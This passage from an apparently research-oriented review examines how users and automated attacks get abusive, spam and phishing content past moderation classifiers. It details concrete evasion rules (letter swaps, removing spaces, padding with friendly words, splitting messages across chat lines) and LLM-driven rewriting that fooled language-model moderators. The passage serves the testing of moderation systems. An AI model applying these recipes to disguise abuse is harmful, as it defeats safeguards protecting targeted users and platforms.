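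Much algospeak isn't evasion, because the text breaks no rule, as when a summary of a crime film mentions a killing. Zhao cites interviews in which TikTok creators described moderation as inconsistent and biased, and said they used algospeak mainly to avoid it and reach their audience. Kendra Calhoun, a researcher interviewed by the Illinois News Bureau about a study of TikTok, said that users of all backgrounds censor their own language, but that those most afraid of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies coded language in posts from TikTok and Bluesky, warns that such language is not in itself a sign of harmful intent, since vulnerable people may use it to protect themselves.

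A classifier that learns to treat coded words as a sign of abuse could remove the posts of people who adopted the code because they feared unfair removal. That classifier would score well on a test containing only disguised abuse, so the tester also needs disguised harmless posts to notice the problem.

Estimates of how often people disguise abusive posts depend on what counts as a disguise. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined toxic posts about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. On the Chinese platform Weibo, nearly 40% of toxic passages used some form of variation, about five times the share of disguised messages in Wang and colleagues' sample. But two thirds of these were slang and memes from the gaming community, which members may use without thinking of filters. Only 5% of toxic passages used substitutions based on sound or appearance. Using another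 definition, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in the text accompanying at least 11% of potentially harmful teen videos on Douyin and Kwai.

Heavy disguise can also make a message harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) used seven language models in an experiment on COVID-19 misinformation at five levels of disguise. As the disguise became heavier, both detection and understanding fell. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show at what point human readers would give up. The trade-off can't be equally steep for every trick, since the attack developed with 370 survey participants evaded nearly all detection and most people could still read the text.

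### Users who respond to the filter

Most of these studies use only the finished text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) used full chat histories from Roblox, an online gaming platform, which show what users wrote after the filter blocked a message. This is much better evidence of intent, because a strange spelling on its own could be a typing error, but one that appears straight after a blocked message and repeats its meaning is probably an attempt to get past the filter.

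In the Roblox chats the researchers reviewed, users most often split the blocked message across consecutive lines. The filter checked each line separately, but other players could read the lines together. Users repeated, continued or repaired the message until enough of it was visible. The researchers selected these chats to find different kinds of evasion, so the study doesn't show how many Roblox users do this.

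These users carry out a simple form of the decision-based search described earlier, with quick feedback and no software. They also change where one text ends and the next begins, which most attacks on classifiers hold fixed. TextFooler and ANTHRO, for example, alter a single text and submit it whole. If a user splits an insult across several messages, a test that feeds a classifier one message at a time would record harmless fragments and no evasion, even though the players had read the insult. For chat, the tester has to decide whether success means getting one message accepted or getting the meaning across in a conversation.

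### Simple tricks on phishing pages

Ordinary users might rely on simple tricks only because they lack the skill or motivation for anything else. Criminals have more to gain, and Apruzzese and colleagues looked for sophisticated attacks among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal login details. They used records from a security company whose detector combines several image classifiers. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages associated with the 40 most frequently targeted websites, and it passed them on for human review. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

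The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages did not include the company's name, and six obscured words such as "log in", for instance by misspelling them. None of these tricks requires gradients or any other calculation based on the classifier, and phishers have used some of them against text-reading software for decades.

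A phishing page made by guesswork can look just like one made with a gradient method, and Apruzzese and colleagues write that only the attacker could say for certain which method was used. They still think it sensible to conclude that attackers would choose methods that work with little effort over ones that take more. That inference is reasonable for phishing images, but it is only indirect evidence about text.

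The sample is also limited to pages the detector could not classify confidently, so reviewers never saw fake pages that it confidently classified as genuine. If a few criminals used sophisticated methods successfully, the sample would miss their pages.

### What the samples leave out

Any collection of posts that a filter has caught overrepresents the tricks that the filter catches well. Suppose users disguise 1,000 abusive posts, half with misspellings and half with code words, and the filter catches 90% of the misspelled posts but only 10% of the coded ones. The platform's records of removed posts will then contain 450 misspelled posts and 50 coded ones. A tester who studies those records will conclude that nine in ten attackers misspell words. The tester will then prepare mainly for misspellings, which the filter already handles, even though nine in ten of the abusive posts still online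 use code words.

Searching public posts avoids this problem, but researchers have to know roughly what to look for. ANTHRO finds spellings that sound and look like a known word, so it would find "fooolish" but would not connect "unalive" with "die". *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese online reviews, acknowledges that its collection covers rare and novel expressions poorly, and that codes vary between regions and change over time. Even strong language models often failed to detect the codes in the collection, so a tester can't rely on a model to find the missing ones.

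Researchers also usually have to guess the writer's intention. Ye and colleagues told their crowdworkers that people alter spellings to avoid filters, attract attention or make a joke. Wang and colleagues note that people often abbreviate for convenience, yet abbreviations make up 15.7% of their supposedly deliberate disguises. Even the football fan's "fooolish" could be drawn out for emphasis. The 600,000 spellings from ANTHRO therefore show how people write, but only some are evidence of filter evasion.

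Researchers could reduce the first two problems by reading a random sample of everything users submit to a platform, including what the filter accepts. This would take far more work than Wang and colleagues' study, which drew on collections that already contained a lot of abuse. If 1% of a platform's posts were toxic and people had disguised 8% of those, annotators would have to read about 150,000 posts to find 121 disguised ones. They would still overlook any coded language they didn't recognise.

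## Imitating an unskilled attacker with simple rules

A tester who has few examples of users' disguised posts can write the common tricks as rules and have a program apply them. This is a heuristic attack, meaning one that needs no knowledge of language technology. Researchers have tried such attacks on toxicity classifiers since 2017, often with as much success as far more elaborate ones. It is less clear how closely the attacks match what real users do, because a program can apply a simple trick in ways that a person wouldn't.

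### Typing errors and added words, 2017 and 2018

At its launch, the website for Perspective, a tool from Google and its Jigsaw unit, let anyone type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting phrases from the site and altered the offensive words by hand. They doubled or swapped letters, put a dot inside a word or spaced out its letters. On 24 February 2017, the original phrases scored between 79% and 91% and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. The score for "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when two letters of "stupid" were swapped.

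The nine phrases show that such edits existed, but not how often a user's first attempt would have worked. Hosseini and colleagues could see the scores, and their attacker keeps trying edits until the score drops. They noticed that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings. But an edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so a user could have kept a list of successful spellings. Perspective seems to have relied heavily on particular words, since "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" still scored 84%.

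Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, turned tricks like these into automatic rules and tested them on seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. Two take short sequences of characters as input, and five take whole words. The table gives the range of their F1 scores on hateful texts. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful), and a perfect score is 1.

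| Change to the hateful texts | Two character-based classifiers | Five word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Swap two letters inside words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Replace letters with numbers | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Insert spaces inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| Remove all spaces | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Add 10 to 50 common English words | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |
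| Add 10 to 50 words typical of harmless training texts | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 |

A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and treats every other string of letters as the same unknown word. Removing the spaces from a post turns the whole post into one unknown word, but leaves intact most of the letter sequences that a character-based classifier learned. When Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the classifiers on altered texts, most of them recovered much of their lost performance, but the word-based classifiers still scored no more than 0.02 on texts without spaces.

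Adding words, by contrast, works because the classifier bases its decision on the whole text, while a hateful sentence stays hateful however much friendly text follows it. Gröndahl and colleagues compare this to the "good word" attacks already known from research on spam filters. Against the character-based classifiers, words chosen from the classifier's own training data lowered F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02 more than common English words did. The choice mattered more for one of the word-based classifiers, whose F1 fell to 0.15 with words from the training data and 0.27 with common words.

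Finally, Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added the word "love". The word-based classifiers' scores fell to 0.01 or less. On Perspective, the scores for the nine phrases from 2017 fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that readers can recover the message with some effort, but they did not test this.

### What has become of Perspective

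Google had changed Perspective by 2018. When Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the altered phrases from 2017, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94, so most of the old edits no longer worked. Ye and colleagues' 2022 resubmissions, described in the previous section, had a similar result.

Jigsaw later developed a model that reads characters instead of a fixed list of words. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, tested it on comments after disguising up to half of the letters. It separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than the older Perspective at every level of disguise, though both did worse as more letters were disguised. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters disguised, it did as well on such comments as it had on undisguised ones. Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages, but at first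 kept the older models for existing languages, including English. Attacks on the English service from around that time therefore don't show how well the new model resists them.

Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 because there is less demand for a separate tool of its kind, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the published attacks on the live service. Their success rates apply to particular past versions and should not serve as estimates for a current moderation system.

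### The six rules of ROCKET

Chen and colleagues call their rule-based attack, whose results on toxic posts appear in earlier sections, ROCKET. They collected candidate rules from disguised posts by real users, the experience of senior practitioners, research papers, reports on adversarial competitions and their own intuition. They kept the rules that were common, quick to compute and easy to apply without outside knowledge:

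1. Insert a space into a word.
2. Insert an irrelevant character.
3. Delete a character.
4. Swap two neighbouring characters.
5. Substitute a character.
6. Add distracting words before or after the text.

ROCKET uses only the classifier's decision to accept or reject a text. It first applies the sixth rule, which adds the distracting words. It then excludes very common words, such as "the", and picks a small batch of the remaining words at random (four for toxic posts). It applies randomly chosen spelling rules to the batch and submits the results. If none passes before it reaches a limit, it moves on to another batch. Unlike TextFooler, it doesn't try to find the most influential words.

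Chen and colleagues also assembled Advbench, which has two text collections for testing attacks on each of five security tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake product reviews, toxic posts, spam emails and sensitive information in company emails. They trained a BERT classifier on each collection, and the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered texts ranged from 92.1% to 99.7%.

### Reading the results

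The table gives each attack's success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets. It lists the collections from the shortest texts to the longest. The lengths are for the versions with equal numbers of banned and acceptable texts.

| Collection | Average words | ROCKET | DeepWordBug, stronger setting | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic tweets | 14 | 72.4% (18.5) | 85.4% (21.7) | 56.8% (139) | 10.4% (78.5) |
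| Sensitive emails, EDENCE | 22 | 84.5% (20.9) | 79.9% (26.6) | 90.3% (141) | 23.9% (94.7) |
| Sensitive emails, FAS | 29 | 82.0% (52.8) | 77.6% (40.3) | 92.4% (306) | 17.4% (131) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 58 | 64.2% (78.9) | 57.6% (45.9) | 40.4% (451) | 12.5% (202) |
| Computer-written fake reviews | 67 | 97.2% (37.1) | 68.8% (75.3) | 94.6% (401) | 18.2% (360) |
| Unverified beauty reviews | 100 | 38.7% (219) | 12.4% (162) | 43.0% (1,625) | 9.0% (740) |
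| Spam, SpamAssassin | 309 | 1.1% (60.1) | 0.0% (264) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.2% (962) |
| Spam, Enron | 312 | 6.5% (56.9) | 0.0% (182) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.1% (682) |
| Unreliable news | 499 | 7.2% (300) | 0.2% (287) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.4% (1,294) |
| Satirical news | 647 | 4.4% (324) | 1.9% (431) | 30.6% (5,102) | 2.9% (1,889) |

Chen and colleagues also tested PWWS, SememePSO and a weaker setting of DeepWordBug, none of which had the highest success rate on any collection. ROCKET had the highest rate on four collections and the second highest on the other six. BERT-Attack had the highest on five, but it needed between 6 and 72 times as many queries as ROCKET. ROCKET would usually be the better choice for an attacker when each attempt takes time or risks a ban.

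The comparison is somewhat unfair to TextFooler and the other attacks that normally use scores, because Chen and colleagues gave every attack only the classifier's decisions. It also leaves out attacks designed to use only decisions, such as HQA-Attack, so it doesn't show whether simple rules would beat a specialised attack with the same access.

ROCKET looks better if attacks must also preserve the text's meaning. Annotators gave its fake reviews an average validity of 1.78 out of 2, compared with 0.45 for BERT-Attack's. With the same correction as in the earlier table on toxic posts, at most 34% of ROCKET's attacks on beauty reviews both succeeded and fully kept the meaning, compared with 10% of BERT-Attack's. DeepWordBug's fake reviews scored 2.00, but its attacks on these two collections succeeded less often than ROCKET's.

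The annotators did not rate emails or news, so nobody can make this correction for the collections where BERT-Attack has its largest leads. Those leads may be partly illusory, because replacing one word in a company email can remove the detail that made the email sensitive.

### Why spam and news were harder

The choice of task changed the results more than the choice of attack did. ROCKET succeeded on 97.2% of the computer-written reviews but only 1.1% of the SpamAssassin emails, where no method exceeded 2.2%. On the other spam collection, ROCKET reached 6.5% and no other method exceeded 1.4%. Testing on only one task would therefore be misleading, because the classifier appeared nearly immune to all of these attacks on spam but vulnerable on fake reviews.

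Text length may explain part of the difference. ROCKET succeeded on 64% to 97% of texts in the five collections that average fewer than 70 words, on 39% of the 100-word reviews, and on at most 7.2% in the four collections that average over 300 words. A long text gives the classifier more evidence, so a few misspelled words leave most of it intact.

ROCKET's distracting words also had less effect on long texts because they made up a smaller share of the text. Chen and colleagues added 180 words to each toxic post, so about 93% of a typical altered tweet was padding. They added only 40 items to each spam email, or about 11% of the result. For news articles, they put most of the padding at the end. BERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the classifier may never have received that padding in the longest articles.

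But length can't be the whole explanation. The computer-written reviews contained only about 14% padding, yet ROCKET did best on them. BERT-Attack succeeded on 30.6% of the satirical news articles, the longest texts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, decision-only attacks also succeeded on most of the long film reviews.

The classifiers' ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, since it was 99.1% on the computer-written reviews and 99.3% on SpamAssassin. Perhaps the classifier recognised computer-written reviews by subtle regularities that small edits disturb, while spam contains many independent signs, such as prices and sales phrases. Chen and colleagues did not separate the effects of length and task. A tester could separate them by cutting the same spam emails to 50, 100 and 300 words and attacking each version.

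### How closely ROCKET resembles an ordinary user

The padding is the least realistic part of ROCKET. For toxic posts, it consists of 180 copies of one friendly five-letter word, or 1,080 characters with spaces. The average altered tweet differed from the original by 1,083 characters, so the five spelling rules account for only about three. Twitter limited ordinary posts to 280 characters at the time, so a user could not have published these tweets. Chen and colleagues report no test with less padding, so it is unclear how much of the 72.4% would remain within the limit.

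A simple filter that counts repeated words could also catch padding such as 180 copies of the same word. The detector of word substitutions described earlier flagged 30% of ROCKET's successful tweets as altered and restored 13%, but it flagged only 2% of the successful computer-written reviews. Chen and colleagues conclude that defences need to improve to deal with real attackers, but this detector was designed for a different kind of attack.

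ROCKET's mixture of tricks also differs from what users do. In Wang and colleagues' sample, few disguised messages surrounded the abuse with harmless sentences, and the most common trick was to use words that sound alike, for which ROCKET has no rule. Chen and colleagues show five real posts as evidence, all in Chinese, three with altered characters and two with unrelated text added. The ten collections in Advbench are in English, and people writing in English may prefer other tricks.

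ROCKET also uses information that an annoyed user wouldn't have. The word counts used to choose its distracting words give it only a small advantage, because Gröndahl and colleagues found that common English words often worked nearly as well as words from the training data. Chen and colleagues gave it a larger advantage by choosing the amount of padding and the number of edits partly by how well the attack performed. The average of 18.5 queries per tweet doesn't include the trials that led to these settings.

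Even 18.5 attempts would be a lot for one comment. Under the Facebook penalties described earlier, a user who received a strike for each rejected version would get a weeks-long posting ban before reaching that number. A program that queries the classifier directly can make the attempts in seconds.

Unlike the people it imitates, though, ROCKET picks words at random, so it may waste attempts on "referee" when a person would start with the insult. Its success rate could therefore be higher or lower than that of ordinary users. A closer imitation would alter the insult first, respect the platform's length limit, stop after a few attempts and fix all its settings before the first query.

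### A 2025 paper with older results

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report that simple changes got up to 86.8% of hateful tweets past Perspective. These results probably come from an earlier period in Perspective's history, since the paper's online references date from 2019 and Kahu and Ahuja mention presenting the findings in class.

Their attacker can see scores and send 50 queries per second. For most of the seven attacks, the program first finds the most toxic words with a deletion test like TextFooler's. This extra access helped little. Swapping letters in the two most toxic words moved 31.2% of the tweets out of the toxic range, while removing all the spaces moved 79.8% and replacing them with another character moved 78.5%. The changes to spaces need no queries because they don't depend on knowing which words are toxic.

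The 86.8% comes from combining replaced spaces with disguised letters, and it includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score. Without those tweets, the figure is 79.8%, the same as for removing the spaces alone. The measure also favors the attacker, because a tweet that fell from 0.70 to 0.60 left the range that Kahu and Ahuja call toxic, although a platform with a threshold of 0.50 would still have removed it. Kahu and Ahuja checked meaning only by showing some altered sentences to classmates, who agreed that the hateful meaning remained.

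### Simple rules on a live chat filter

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the chat filter in use on the streaming site Twitch. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent messages through it in channels that only the research team could see. They took 50 offensive expressions that AutoMod blocked every time in plain spelling and had GPT-4o write sentences with altered versions of them.

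| Change | Share of messages blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Respell the word but keep its sound | 42% |
| Add spaces | 22% |
| Add punctuation | 20% |
| Mask some letters | 4% |

These rules imitate an ordinary user more closely than ROCKET does, because they involve no search and only one attempt per message. AutoMod still caught some of the most common slurs in nearly every altered form. Shukla and colleagues did not ask readers whether they understood the altered messages, and a heavily masked word may be hard to recognise. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of visually altered Chinese text, points out that a missed text is weaker evidence against a classifier if the visible text no longer supports the intended reading.

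Sending messages automatically caused problems that a person typing them would probably have avoided. Twitch repeatedly banned the test accounts, although they stayed within its published rate limits, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts. Many abusive users also wouldn't need to disguise their messages. AutoMod at its strictest setting caught only 22% of the hateful messages in four unaltered collections, and most of those it missed contained no swear words.

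### Language models as moderators

Better training can reduce the effect of simple rules, but more for some rules than for others. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested a detector for harmful chat conversations on 500 altered samples. Writing half of the Chinese content words in Latin letters changed its F1 by only 0.001, and replacing up to half of the text with English changed it by 0.004. A user who altered only the offending words might do more damage. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on disguised texts still made errors on 35% of texts with altered spacing, 36% of texts with inserted symbols and 27% of texts with changes based on sound.

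Users' disguises still work on general-purpose language models, even though these models recognize far more unusual spellings than the classifiers of 2018 did. For *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 disguised posts from Chinese shopping, social and local-service platforms. They gave the posts, unchanged, to seven leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told the models to act as moderators. The models missed between 31.7% and 43.3% of the posts, or 38.4% on average. Every post had escaped a platform's moderation until a user reported it, so the models would probably miss a smaller share of disguised posts in general.

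Jian and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the posts over twelve rounds. The model received the moderator's decisions and written reasons and searched for a strategy that worked across a group of similar posts. The average share of posts that got past the moderators and still conveyed the harmful meaning rose to 80.3%. Abusive posts were the hardest to disguise, at 62.5%, while pornographic posts reached 91.7%.

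Another language model judged whether the posts kept their meaning, and human checkers agreed with 83.8% of the successes they reviewed. The checkers also recognised harm in many posts the model had counted as failures, so Jian and colleagues consider the success rates conservative.

An ordinary user has neither the moderator's reasons nor a program that resubmits a group of 25 posts twelve times, which takes at least 300 queries. The result also depends on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a permissive DeepSeek model reached 73.0% and the smaller Qwen3-32B reached 39.9%. GPT-5.5 reached 12.3%, mainly because it refused, removed the violation or returned a warning in 79% of cases. Someone who pasted an abusive post into a chatbot like that would usually not get a usable disguised version.

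## Measuring skill, time and effort with human attackers

Researchers can recruit people to get texts past a classifier and record what the attacks require, instead of imitating attackers with a program such as ROCKET. The few who have done this have found that people need far fewer queries than most programs do, but they have rarely measured how much time or skill the attacks required.

### Three kinds of skill

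Skill can mean knowledge of machine learning, of the subject or community, or of one platform. A machine-learning specialist can train a surrogate classifier and work out which words influence it. A long-standing member of the football forum may know a nickname for the referee that fans take as an insult but outsiders would not notice. Someone who has had dozens of comments deleted there has learned roughly what the forum removes. A person can have any one of these skills without the others, so a threat model with an "expert" attacker should specify the kind of expertise.

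Experiments have measured these skills unevenly. One compared crowdworkers with language technology researchers but gives no figures for the researchers. Others recruited people who knew about hate speech or belonged to a stereotyped group, but didn't compare them with people who lacked that knowledge. The evidence on familiarity with a platform is mostly observational. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* describes how players reworded messages in response to the filter, but not how much practice they needed. The disguised posts that Jian and colleagues collected don't show who wrote them, how long they took or how many earlier versions failed.

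### Forty-three crowdworkers and 170 film reviews

The most direct comparison of human and automated attacks is *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, by Mozes and colleagues (2021). They asked 43 crowdworkers to change words in film reviews so that a RoBERTa classifier would misclassify negative reviews as positive, or the reverse. Each participant practised on twelve texts and then attacked four reviews, which produced 170 usable attempts in total. The researchers also ran four automated attacks on the same reviews.

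Participants saw the classifier's score after every change, and colours showed how much each word influenced it. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and they had to keep the sentiment and grammar intact. They also had to try at least 15 versions of each review before moving on. Other crowdworkers then rated the sentiment of the resulting reviews.

The table's third column of figures is the product of the first two, and estimates how often an attack both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. The query counts cover only attacks that succeeded and kept the sentiment.

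| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successes that kept the sentiment | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE (replacement only) | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The crowdworkers fooled the classifier more often than BAE and GeneticAttack did, but they come last when only attacks that preserve the sentiment count. This is surprising, because people can tell whether a word changes the meaning, while the programs have to estimate it. The task was probably part of the reason. In the practice round, where participants could swap words without preserving the meaning, they succeeded 86% of the time. Under pressure to change the score, some of them apparently changed the meaning in the main task too.

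The count of 10.9 queries greatly overstates people's efficiency because it excludes the queries used to colour the words. Colouring takes about one query per word, so the total for a typical long film review of 215 words would be about 226, not far below BAE's 293.

The work was also slow. Participants took 111 minutes on average to attack their four reviews, or about 28 minutes each. If 28% of the attempts produced a valid success, each valid success took roughly an hour and 40 minutes. This probably overstates the working time. The times varied widely, perhaps because some people took breaks, and the 15-version minimum kept people working after they had succeeded. But Mozes and colleagues had expected the whole job to take less than an hour, which suggests that testers should measure the time rather than estimate it.

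Academic researchers with experience in language technology had an even lower success rate than the crowdworkers. Mozes and colleagues don't report the rate, the number of researchers or how often the researchers kept the sentiment. Perhaps the researchers followed the rule about meaning more strictly. The interface also gave everyone scores and word rankings that would otherwise take skill to obtain, which removed much of the advantage of knowing machine learning. The result is poor evidence that such knowledge is useless to an attacker.

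The 48.8% success rate can't be used as an estimate for moderation either. Changing the strongest word in a review easily changes its sentiment, whereas someone posting abuse can misspell an insult without losing its meaning. The participants could not add text or split it up, which real users can do, but they had much better feedback than real users get. Some of these differences raise the success rate and others lower it. The failed attempts also averaged only 17.5 queries, barely more than the required minimum, so some might have succeeded with more.

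### Twenty attempts against a hidden spam filter

An older experiment gave people much less help. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 crowdworkers to edit spam and phishing emails. Participants worked on at most two emails and could submit up to 20 versions of each. They could not see the filter, a simple classifier that combines evidence from 500 individual words. After each submission they learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if not, how close their version was to the original. They earned between $1 and $5 per email, depending on their best score.

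The filter blocked 77% of submissions. For some randomly chosen emails, the researchers reversed the filter's decision 10% of the time, and the share blocked rose to 82%. In both conditions the share fell as participants made more attempts, but it fell faster when the feedback was reliable. This is some of the best evidence that familiarity with a particular target helps, although it covers only 20 attempts rather than months of using a platform.

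The 77% is the share of submissions that failed, but it is easy to misread as the share of people who failed. If every submission had an independent 23% chance of getting through, 73% of people would have succeeded at least once after five submissions. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from them, so testers need to report results by person as well as by submission. *Moderator* (2024) does this for a filter on an image generator. Participants who didn't know the filter's rules had 15 attempts at each task, and 65% of them never got past it.

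In the spam experiment, where people could edit freely, synonyms made up less than 3% of the edits and changes of one or two characters more than 45%. Some of those character changes were swaps between short words that happen to differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character changes produced something that isn't in a dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. The crowdworkers who attacked film reviews swapped whole words because the interface allowed nothing else.

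Ke and colleagues also found that people spent more time on their next version after their score improved, and less after two blocked submissions in a row. Automated attacks don't reduce their effort in this way, so a program that always uses its full budget of 20 queries is more persistent than many of the people it is supposed to represent.

The filter was far simpler than current classifiers. The scoring program measured closeness to the original by comparing words, so nobody checked whether readers would still have understood the emails. The blocking rates are too old to apply to a modern system, but attackers' reactions to failure may have changed less.

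### Trained attackers and hate-speech classifiers

Research on hate speech has used attackers with more relevant knowledge. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained 20 people to write texts that a RoBERTa classifier would get wrong. The attackers worked flexible hours over four months at £16 an hour, supervised by two experts in online hate. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of four rounds. The share of texts that fooled it fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

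Vidgen and colleagues report that their attackers became more skilled and wrote harder texts, but the classifier also improved, so the success rates don't measure how much the attackers' experience helped. A tester could measure this by having newcomers and experienced attackers attack the same version of the classifier.

In the final round, each attacker also studied online forums relevant to one targeted group, which gave them some community knowledge. Again, all the attackers did this while facing a new classifier, so the effect of studying the forums is unknown.

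The project shows why the number of attackers matters. After the second round, the classifier performed well on new texts by attackers whose other texts were in its training data, but substantially worse on texts by attackers not represented there. Each attacker evidently had their own habits. So a test with only two or three attackers may miss weaknesses that another would find, even if they work for many hours.

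Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, recruited seven people for 30 hours each to attack a German hate-speech classifier. All seven knew some computational linguistics, and three had studied hate-speech detection. In the first round, without guidance on how to attack, they fooled the classifier with 41.3% of their texts. This rate combines all seven people, so it doesn't show whether those who had studied hate-speech detection did better, and the group was too small for a reliable comparison.

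Both projects counted a harmless text as a success if the classifier called it hateful, so these rates are higher or lower than the true evasion rate by an unknown amount. The attackers also wrote new texts, which is a different task from getting a particular deleted comment back online.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) tested community knowledge more directly, by having 20 members of stereotyped groups try to make a language model produce harmful output. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, in sessions of about 45 minutes, and rated effort higher than every other kind of workload they were asked about, including mental demand and frustration. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how much the participants' knowledge of the stereotypes contributed.

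### Why the fewest queries took the most days

In 2021, security practitioners ran a contest in which teams tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues later analysed its records. Teams could edit the pages' HTML, the code behind a web page, but the pages had to look the same in a browser. Each detector returned a probability that a page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Teams were ranked by their numbers of evasions and queries, both shown on a public leaderboard.

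In a 42-day contest, four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Each team needed at least 70 queries, because it had to submit every page to every detector.

| Final place | People | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | Not reported | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 1 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | Not reported | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

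The two winners were 47% more efficient with queries than the person in third place, but much less efficient with time. They took 42 days, or 84 person-days, while the person in third place took 12. (Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference, but it is sevenfold.) The winners saved 288 queries for up to 72 extra person-days, or four queries per extra day of work. That trade makes sense only if each query matters a great deal, as it did in this contest, where the query count broke ties between perfect scores.

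The two rankings disagree because labour and queries can often substitute for each other. Someone who knows how phishing pages work can plan a change carefully and submit it once, while someone who knows less, or values their time more, can have a program try thousands of versions. The winners made sophisticated changes to the HTML that required subject expertise. The fourth team automated its queries and probably did much less work by hand, although nobody recorded how long the team spent writing the program.

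The leaderboard strengthened this effect. From day 12, every team knew that a perfect score was possible and that they had to use fewer than 608 queries to win. The winners said they had considered building a copy of the detectors, which would have taken many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. Seven hours after the second-placed team finished with 343 queries, the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two lowest counts would have been unlikely without the third-placed contestant's earlier result. Those counts were low partly because the teams had learned from a rival, and their totals don't include that help.

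The labour figures are much less certain than the query counts because they measure calendar days rather than hours worked, and the winners described their approach as waiting to see what others did. If the two winners each worked two hours a day for ten days, and the third-placed contestant worked eight hours a day for 12 days, the winners would have spent 40 hours in total and their rival 96. The winners would then have been more efficient in both queries and labour. The contest's records don't show how much labour each attack took.

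### What to record

Some of the more complete records of human effort come from red-teaming, in which people attack an AI system with permission to find its weaknesses. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours trying to hijack AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The work cost about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked against at least one model. These figures work out to a success rate of 13%, and to about 22 minutes and $52 per success. The totals would be even more useful if they were broken down by person.

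Hours are harder to measure when people work on their own schedule. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack classifiers that guard a chatbot and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, using detailed usage logs calibrated with participants' own reports.

Rewards also affect the other figures. A contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gave more points for shorter successful attacks, so people had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. Their total submissions therefore don't show how many attempts they needed to succeed the first time.

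*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by participants' expertise, the duration, the number of people and whether they worked in teams. A test of a moderation classifier should record these and several other things:

| Record | Details to include |
|---|---|
| People | How many took part, whether they worked alone or shared results, and each person's outcome, including those who never succeeded |
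| Hours | Working time per person and per text, with practice and preparation listed separately from the attack, and calendar days given only as an addition |
| Prior skill | Knowledge of machine learning, of the subject or community and of the platform, each assessed before the test |
| Tools | Software, word lists, surrogate classifiers, chatbots with their versions, and any scores or word rankings on the screen |
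| Money | Pay, prizes and what earned them, plus spending on accounts, computing and paid services |
| Queries | Every query to the target or a surrogate, including those a tool made automatically, with the number before the first success given separately |
| Failed attempts | Every rejected version and when it was submitted, texts the attacker gave up on, and versions that passed but lost their meaning |

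## Choosing between the worst-case attacker and the likely one

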